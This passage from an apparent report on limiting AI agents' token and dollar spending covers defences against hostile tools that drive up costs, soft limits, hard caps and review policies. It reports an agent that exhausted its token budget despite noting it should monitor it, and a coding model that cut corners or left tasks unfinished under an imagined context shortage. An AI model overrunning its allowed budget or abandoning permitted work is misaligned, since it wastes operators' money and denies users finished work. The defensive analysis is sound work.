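| Oversized tool result | about 65% | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Repeated errors | about 55% | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without the reserve, containment reduced task success more than the attacks did. The attacks alone lowered success from 76% to between 55% and 65%, and the grants then lowered it to between 21% and 31%, which would have helped an attacker who wanted to disrupt the service. The reserve brought success back to about the level of the plan-only agent, and recovery never used more than 39% of the reserved tokens.

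Much of the system's value therefore comes from its ability to stop a step without losing the task. A fixed cap that also let tasks resume might provide much of the same benefit, but the study did not test one.

Of the steps the host tried to recover, 77% eventually succeeded under the history attack, 81% under oversized results and 59% under repeated errors. A fresh history removes planted text but doesn't fix a tool that keeps failing.

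The limit of three recoveries may explain the drop to 43%, because the history attack at its highest level interfered up to four times in a task. At the three milder levels, the full system completed as many tasks as the plan-only agent or slightly more. An operator could allow more recoveries, but each would give an attacker another chance to spend the reserve.

### Where calibrated grants fit

This design suits work such as customer service, where the operator knows the types of task, can write the steps in advance and can check in a database whether a step succeeded. The operator of an open-ended coding agent can't rely on any of these conditions. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such agents have no complete plan before they run, because each action depends on the result of the last one.

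They also used their running cost forecast to set a more flexible limit for coding. When they replayed 288 recorded runs, stopping according to the forecast used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved their tasks.

Calibration also goes out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same text could take up to 35% more tokens than on Opus 4.6 and that the new model reasoned more in later turns. If every step in the nine-task example needed 35% more tokens, the grant of 82,000 tokens would cover only as much work as about 61,000 did before, barely enough for the most demanding past step. Khan warns that a provider can also change how it counts tokens mid-session without notice.

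Chen and colleagues' host issues grants only for models it has been calibrated for, so each model upgrade requires new calibration runs. These runs are affordable, since at Qwen's average token use per task, the 354 calibration tasks would take roughly 80 million tokens, or about $320 at Claude Opus 5.5's input price without caching. Writing plans and completion checks for every type of task probably costs more.

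Forecasts also need new data when the workload changes, though perhaps not much. On an unfamiliar type of task, the errors in Ouyang and colleagues' forecasts were 31% to 47% larger than those in the agents' own estimates. After the researchers added 20 tasks of the new type, the forecast errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the agents'.

Maor Lotan and colleagues avoid separate recalibration by adjusting their prediction after every task. If they want one task in ten to exceed the prediction, each overrun raises the setting nine times as much as each task within the prediction lowers it, so the changes cancel out when one task in ten overruns. They prove a bound on how far the average share of tasks within the prediction can fall below the target. Their method predicts the number of interactions, not tokens, and they did not test it against attackers. A gradual attack could raise their limit,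 as it could other limits that follow recent costs, but it would not change Chen and colleagues' fixed figures.

### Agent Contracts

An operator without enough past runs can set budgets by hand. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a contract that lists its inputs and outputs, permitted tools, resource budgets, time limit and criteria for success. An agent can pass part of its budget to sub-agents, but their combined budgets can't exceed its own. Exceeding any budget ends the contract.

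Ye and Tan also keep a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, but use it for coordination and unexpected usage rather than for recovery from verified work. Tokens that one agent leaves unused go into a pool for the others. This helps when legitimate tasks vary in size, but an agent under attack could also draw on the pool. Chen and colleagues return unused tokens to a common pool too, but a step that has used up its allocation can't draw on it.

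In Ye and Tan's main experiment, one agent wrote programs for 70 coding problems and another reviewed them. Under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, the agents used 3,461 tokens on average. Without a token limit and with up to six rounds, they used 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems with the contract and 60.0% without it, a difference of five problems that was not statistically significant.

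The token budget probably caused little of this difference, because the average run used only 7% of it. The limit on rounds and the prompts that showed agents how much they had left are more likely causes. A few very large runs also raised the average for runs without a contract, whose standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean.

In a second experiment, three agents worked together on 50 research topics, and their assigned budgets never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the host halted it, because each call's token count was available only afterwards. Khan later worked around a fault in the software and used the contracts to check calls against the cap in advance, and no call went over it.

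*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats Agent Contracts as the closest earlier work on dividing budgets, and adds rules for keeping the totals correct when parts of a system lose contact. Ye and Tan tested no attacks, so their results are evidence about runaway loops, not about a tool designed to spend whatever the contract allows.

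## Setting thresholds for a group of agents, with a worked example

Most operators run many agents on several kinds of work, and one limit rarely suits all of them. Suppose a company's agents do the following work each month:

| Task type | Runs a month | Median cost | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support questions | 300,000 | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| Bug repairs | 100,000 | $0.60 | $9 |
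| Code migrations | 2,000 | $25 | $180 |

These figures are invented, though $9 is close to the 99th percentile of cost for the developers' requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The calculations below assume that costs within each type follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

### Grouping runs and recording what they cost

If the operator pooled all the runs, the 99th percentile would be about $6.40. An alarm at that level would go off for 95% of the migrations, while a support question could cost more than a hundred times the median for its type without setting it off. The operator therefore needs separate records for each type of task. Differences between types can be much larger than in this example. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as multi-turn chats about code.

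The model and its settings also affect cost. In Smékal's experiment, raising the thinking effort from low to maximum increased the typical cost of the same tasks from 12 to 56 cents. But each split leaves fewer runs per group. Only about 20 of the 2,000 migrations cost more than their 99th percentile, and in a group of 100 runs only one would. Small groups therefore need a lower percentile or a broader category.

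Runs that an old cap stopped early can distort the records. Suppose the host has so far stopped any repair that reached $5, as about 3.4% do. Counting these as $5 runs puts the 99th percentile at exactly $5, so the new limit is the same as the old cap. Leaving them out puts it at about $4.40. If the operator adopts $4.40 as the new cap and repeats the calculation a month later, the result falls to $3.90, and each round cuts off more legitimate repairs.

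Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each incomplete observation up to the point where it ended. For agent costs, it works like this:

share of runs costing more than x = the product of (1 − runs finishing at c ÷ runs that reached c), over every cost c up to x at which a run finished

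Suppose seven repairs finished at $1, $2, $2, $3, $4, $6 and $8, and the host stopped three others at $3, $5 and $5. The estimated share of repairs costing more than $5 is 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 × 4/5, or 48%. Treating the stopped repairs as finished would give 20%, and ignoring them would give 29%.

The estimator gives no information about costs above the highest cap. If the host stopped every run at $5, the operator can't tell from the records whether the 99th percentile is $6 or $60, and so has to let at least a sample of runs continue past $5, as Maor Lotan and colleagues propose. The estimate is also wrong if staff stopped runs that looked hopeless, since those runs would probably have cost more than the others.

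Stopping a run also gives an incomplete result. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to process millions of items with a budget of 5 million tokens. The host stopped 21 of 60 runs when they reached the budget, and eight of those had produced no output file. When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on one task, and Claude Opus 5 raised its score on another from 0.71 to 0.93.

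However, most of the gap between the agents and their benchmark remained. Before the repeats, 48 of the 60 runs did worse than the same model did when answering items one at a time, and afterwards 47 did. An operator therefore can't assume that a stopped run was about to succeed, or that it was bound to fail. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, because the repeats were new runs rather than continuations.

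### Choosing the soft limit and the hard cap

A reasonable first soft limit is the 99th percentile of each type, or a calibrated figure like those in the previous section. The hard cap has a different purpose, which is to limit the damage when everything else fails. The operator should base it on how much the company can afford to lose:

hard cap = affordable loss ÷ number of runs that can be open at once

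If the company can bear a loss of $10,000, it might divide the money like this:

| Task type | Soft limit | Hard cap | Most runs open at once | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support questions | $0.40 | $5 | 300 | $1,500 |
| Bug repairs | $9 | $60 | 100 | $6,000 |
| Code migrations | $180 | $500 | 5 | $2,500 |

The hard cap for repairs is a hundred times their median cost, and under the assumed distribution only about four legitimate repairs a month would reach it. If the operator could afford to lose only $1,000, the repair cap would be $6 and stop more than 2% of legitimate repairs. The operator would do better to allow fewer repairs at once than to accept such a low cap.

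The formula covers only runs that are open at the same time. If each hostile repair reaches $60 in half an hour and another takes its place, the host can lose $12,000 an hour across its 100 slots. The host also needs a rule for the whole group, such as starting no new repairs once five have reached the hard cap within an hour. Burn-rate alerts can serve the same purpose.

Before letting the soft limit pause runs, the operator should test it in warning-only mode, in which the host records each alarm but lets the run continue. The hard cap stays on. In two weeks, about 50,000 repairs should produce roughly 500 alarms, give or take about 22 by chance. If there are 900, the work has changed or the original records were misleading. Because the flagged runs continue, the operator can also see how much they cost without a pause and how many finished successfully. Someone should check a random sample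 of them to find out why they were expensive.

### Why most alarms are false

A soft limit at the 99th percentile triggers an alarm for 1% of honest runs by design. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 repairs are malicious and 90 of those exceed the $9 limit. The other 99,900 repairs produce 999 alarms, so only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, come from attacks.

People tend to overlook that when an event is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. This error is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to computer security, using the example of a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

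Catching more intrusions does little to raise the share of alarms that are correct. In Axelsson's example, that share is 66% when the detector catches every intrusion and 58% when it misses 30% of them. The rate of false alarms matters far more, and for a spending limit it depends on how often legitimate work is expensive.

What the host should do at an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. In the example, these costs are:

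- $60 for a wrongful cut-off. The run has already spent $9, and twenty minutes of an engineer's time to notice and restart it costs about $53 at the Uber pay mentioned earlier.
- $50 for an attack left running, because it goes on from $9 to the hard cap of $60.
- $4 for a review, which pays for about a minute and a half of the same engineer's time.

If H honest runs and M malicious ones set off the alarm, the net benefit compared with doing nothing is:

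stopping automatically = M × attack cost − H × cut-off cost

pausing for review = M × attack cost − (H + M) × review cost

Stopping every run at the alarm prevents $4,500 of losses but causes $59,940 of wrongful cut-offs. Reviewing all 1,089 runs costs $4,356, so it comes out $144 ahead. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes:

| Situation | Stopping automatically | Pausing for review |
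| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | −$55,440 | +$144 |
| Each attack would cost another $1,000 | +$30,060 | +$85,644 |
| A wrongful cut-off costs $2 | +$2,502 | +$144 |
| Only 5 honest runs set off the alarm | +$4,200 | +$4,120 |
| 20% of runs are malicious | +$852,000 | +$824,800 |

Stopping runs automatically is better than doing nothing once an attack would cost more than about $666. But pausing a run also stops the spending, and a reviewer can then release the honest runs, so expensive attacks alone do not justify automatic stopping. It is better than review only if wrongful cut-offs cost less in total than reviews. In the original example, each wrongful cut-off would have to cost less than $4.36. If each cost $60, at least 93% of alarms would have to be attacks for automatic stopping to be the better choice.

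These conditions do occur. A cut-off does little harm if the user can restart a support question with one click. Attacks may also make up a large share of runs that use a tool the operator already knows to be hostile, and the host should stop those runs without waiting for a review. Automatic stopping is the only protection left when a run reaches its hard cap and nobody is available.

The $144 is too small to rely on. It disappears if pausing an honest run costs an average of 15 cents in delay, or if each review takes two minutes instead of one and a half. But it leaves out the savings from finding honest runs that are stuck. If a tenth of the 999 were stuck and would each have wasted another $20, reviews would save about $2,000 more.

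A higher soft limit improves the result much more:

| Soft limit for repairs | Honest runs paused | Attacks paused | Share of alarms that are attacks | Net benefit of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9 (99th percentile) | 999 | 90 | 8% | $144 |
| $12 (99.5th percentile) | 500 | 90 | 15% | $1,870 |
| $22 (99.9th percentile) | 100 | 90 | 47% | $2,570 |

Each attack spends more before the alarm, but the operator saves more on reviews. This result assumes that the 90 attacks continue to the hard cap. An attacker who stops at $15 would trigger an alarm set at $9 or $12 but not one set at $22. The 99th percentile is therefore a good starting point for testing but not necessarily the right limit to enforce.

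The host can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. For agents, the host could keep the $9 threshold but pause a run only if it has also made no verified progress for some time. If 90% of the attacks over the threshold and 10% of the honest runs over it meet this second condition, the host pauses 81 attacks and 100 honest runs, and reviewing them saves $3,326 more than it costs. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because verified progress is an imperfect sign of honest work.

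### What happens at the threshold

A pause costs less than a cut-off only if the run can continue afterwards. At the soft limit, the host should:

1. Let the current call finish, then save the conversation, the files and a list of any actions whose outcome it doesn't know.
2. Tell the user which limit the run reached.
3. Show what the agent has completed and what the rest will probably cost.
4. Send the decision to a named person, who can add a fixed amount or end the run.
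5. Record the decision, the final cost and whether the task succeeded.

Existing products do parts of this. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time, and a run that crosses one stops with a message naming that limit. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a coding agent that reaches its budget should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and name the next useful step. Codex also keeps "budget-limited" separate from "complete", so that an unfinished task isn't mistaken for a finished one. Only the user or the system can pause or resume the goal.

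Saving the state is hardest when an action may or may not have taken effect. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a host that records each outside action before carrying it out, so that after a crash the record shows which outcomes are uncertain. Like Chen and colleagues' host, it doesn't automatically repeat those actions. It also checks budgets separately from permissions, and a person's approval can't replace a missing permission. An extension should work the same way, so that approving another $13 for a repair doesn't also give the agent access to more systems.

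The cost forecast should come from past runs rather than from the agent's own estimates, which are usually too low. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a new estimate at every turn, and the estimates tended to be too low throughout the run. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

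The operator's records are a better basis for choosing the new limit. In the example, half of the repairs that pass $9 finish by $12, and nine in ten finish by $22. A reviewer who thinks the work is sound can extend the limit to $22. A run that reaches $22 as well is unusual even among expensive repairs, so the second review should be more careful and preferably done by someone else.

Recording each outcome makes the next limit more accurate. Extended runs show what expensive tasks cost, and the decisions show how many alarms came from attacks, faults or hard tasks. After a few months, the operator can replace the assumed costs of $60, $50 and $4 with its own figures.

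### Expensive work and unattended nights

An operator can avoid many false alarms by asking people to declare expensive work in advance. An employee who knows that a repair involves a large part of the code can request a separate budget, with a reason, an owner and an end date. The agent should not be able to make this request, because output from a hostile tool could lead it to do so. If employees declared a third of the 999 honest repairs that cost more than $9, the net benefit of reviews would rise from $144 to about $1,480.

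A short trial, such as converting ten files before a migration of 200, can help set the budget. The budget also needs a margin for variation between reruns. Smékal found that the spread in dollar cost between reruns rose almost in proportion to the average cost, so a job that costs ten times as much needs a margin roughly ten times as large.

Declared budgets let attackers run up larger costs, so these budgets need their own soft limits and hard caps. The operator should also compare each declaration with the final cost. If employees routinely declare $500 for jobs that cost $40, the separate budgets offer little protection.

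Many runs reach their limits while nobody is at work. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), the head of research at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's endorsement on the vendor's own site, but running agents overnight is common.

In the example, about 15 repairs would pass $9 during a ten-hour night, and one or two of them would be attacks. Letting all 15 continue to the hard cap would cost an average of about $62 a night. Pausing them until morning would avoid that loss but delay about 14 honest repairs, so it is worthwhile only if each delay costs less than about $4.50.

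A better option is to give each repair one automatic extension to $22 at night. Nine in ten honest repairs would then finish, and the attacks would cost about $16 a night before the host paused them. If the host can verify progress, it can restrict the extension to runs that have made some. The group-wide rule should still be able to wake someone, because a hundred runs reaching their limits at once is unlikely to be a coincidence.

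### Approving by habit

At the $9 limit, reviewers would receive about 52 requests each working day, and only about four would involve an attack. A reviewer who approved every request would be right more than nine times out of ten, but the operator would then be paying for reviews that didn't prevent any losses.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he drew on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time. He also cited old advice that intruders should act during a site's normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Someone attacking a group of agents could similarly choose the busy week before a software release, when many expensive repairs need approval.

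Inattention quickly makes reviews unprofitable. At $4 per review, reviewers have to recognise 88 of the 90 attacks to cover the cost of their time. If they recognise half, the operator loses about $2,100 a month. Reviewers who see only totals would struggle to recognise even half, since the attacks described earlier look like ordinary work.

Sending reviewers fewer requests would help most. A soft limit of $22 would produce about nine a day, almost half of them attacks. The operator can also require a sentence on what the extra money will pay for, and occasionally insert a fake request to check whether reviewers are paying attention. The host that Zhang describes offers "always allow" and "always deny" as well as asking each time, but for spending, "always allow" would defeat the purpose of review by leaving only the hard cap. If nobody answers a request, the run should stay paused.

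### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent that can see its remaining budget could finish its work before a limit cuts it off. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a test feature that shows the model a running countdown of tokens, so that it can pace its work and end with a summary instead of stopping mid-action. The feature works with Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models through the API, but not in Claude Code. Anthropic recommends first measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile.

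The countdown is advisory. Anthropic warns that the model may exceed the budget if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The limit that Anthropic does enforce covers only the output of a single turn.

The countdown also doesn't measure spending, because it counts each tool result once, while the operator pays each time the model rereads it. In the forty-turn run from the first section, the countdown would include 78,000 tokens of tool results, but the operator would pay for 1.76 million input tokens. Extending the budget partway through also costs money, because the changed number prevents the next call from using the cached history.

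Knowing the budget can improve an agent's work. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed web-search agents how many tool calls they had left. With ten calls of each type, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 10.3% without the display. It needed a hundred calls to reach the same accuracy without the display, and the smaller budget cost 31% less. But with the same ten-call budget, the display raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question because the agent used more of its allowance, so the operator saved money only by setting a smaller budget.

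A display alone doesn't reliably keep agents within their budget. The agents that Sonthalia and colleagues tested could check their remaining tokens at any time, and their instructions warned that the host would end the run at the limit. A third of the runs reached it anyway. In one, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that sent thousands of items to the model and soon used up the remaining tokens.

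Training helps agents stay within a budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, gave two small Qwen models a running count of their budget. Before training, the larger one stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Penalising overspending in training substantially improved both compliance and the number of tasks completed within budget, including for budgets the models had not trained on. No method kept the models within budget in every run.

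Agents trained with the harshest penalty generally complied best, but they completed fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with a milder rule, possibly because they became too cautious near the limit. Agents also adapted to whatever the budget measured. When Lamb and colleagues limited the number of steps, the trained agents packed more tool calls into each step. This is efficient, but it means that a limit on steps doesn't determine the cost.

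Excessive caution also appeared in Devin, a commercial product. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of space left. Cognition solved this by giving the model a window of a million tokens and capping use at 200,000. That model is now old, and the limit was on context rather than money, but operators should still check whether a visible budget lowers the quality of the work. Showing a budget well below normal costs would be especially risky.

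An agent can also help limit spending by reporting that its task is impossible. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs and ended each one at the first such report, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Across 100,000 repairs, that would mean at least 1,600 wrongful cut-offs, compared with 999 false alarms from the soft limit. Such a report is therefore a good reason to pause a run for review, but not to end it automatically.

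These tools can reduce abrupt stops in runs that aren't under attack, especially with models trained to use them, but they can't replace enforcement. The countdown only influences the model, and a model misled by a hostile tool may treat the extra work as worth the overrun. A host can refuse the next call regardless of the model's judgement.

An operator can use both. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a budget that an agent shares with all its sub-agents. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the host can remind the model of the remaining amount every 20,000 tokens, then end the work when the budget runs out. Sub-agents already writing a response finish it first, so the total can go somewhat over the limit. In the repair example, the operator could show the agent a budget equivalent to the soft limit, pause the run if it exceeds that budget, and keep the $60 hard cap out of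 the agent's control.
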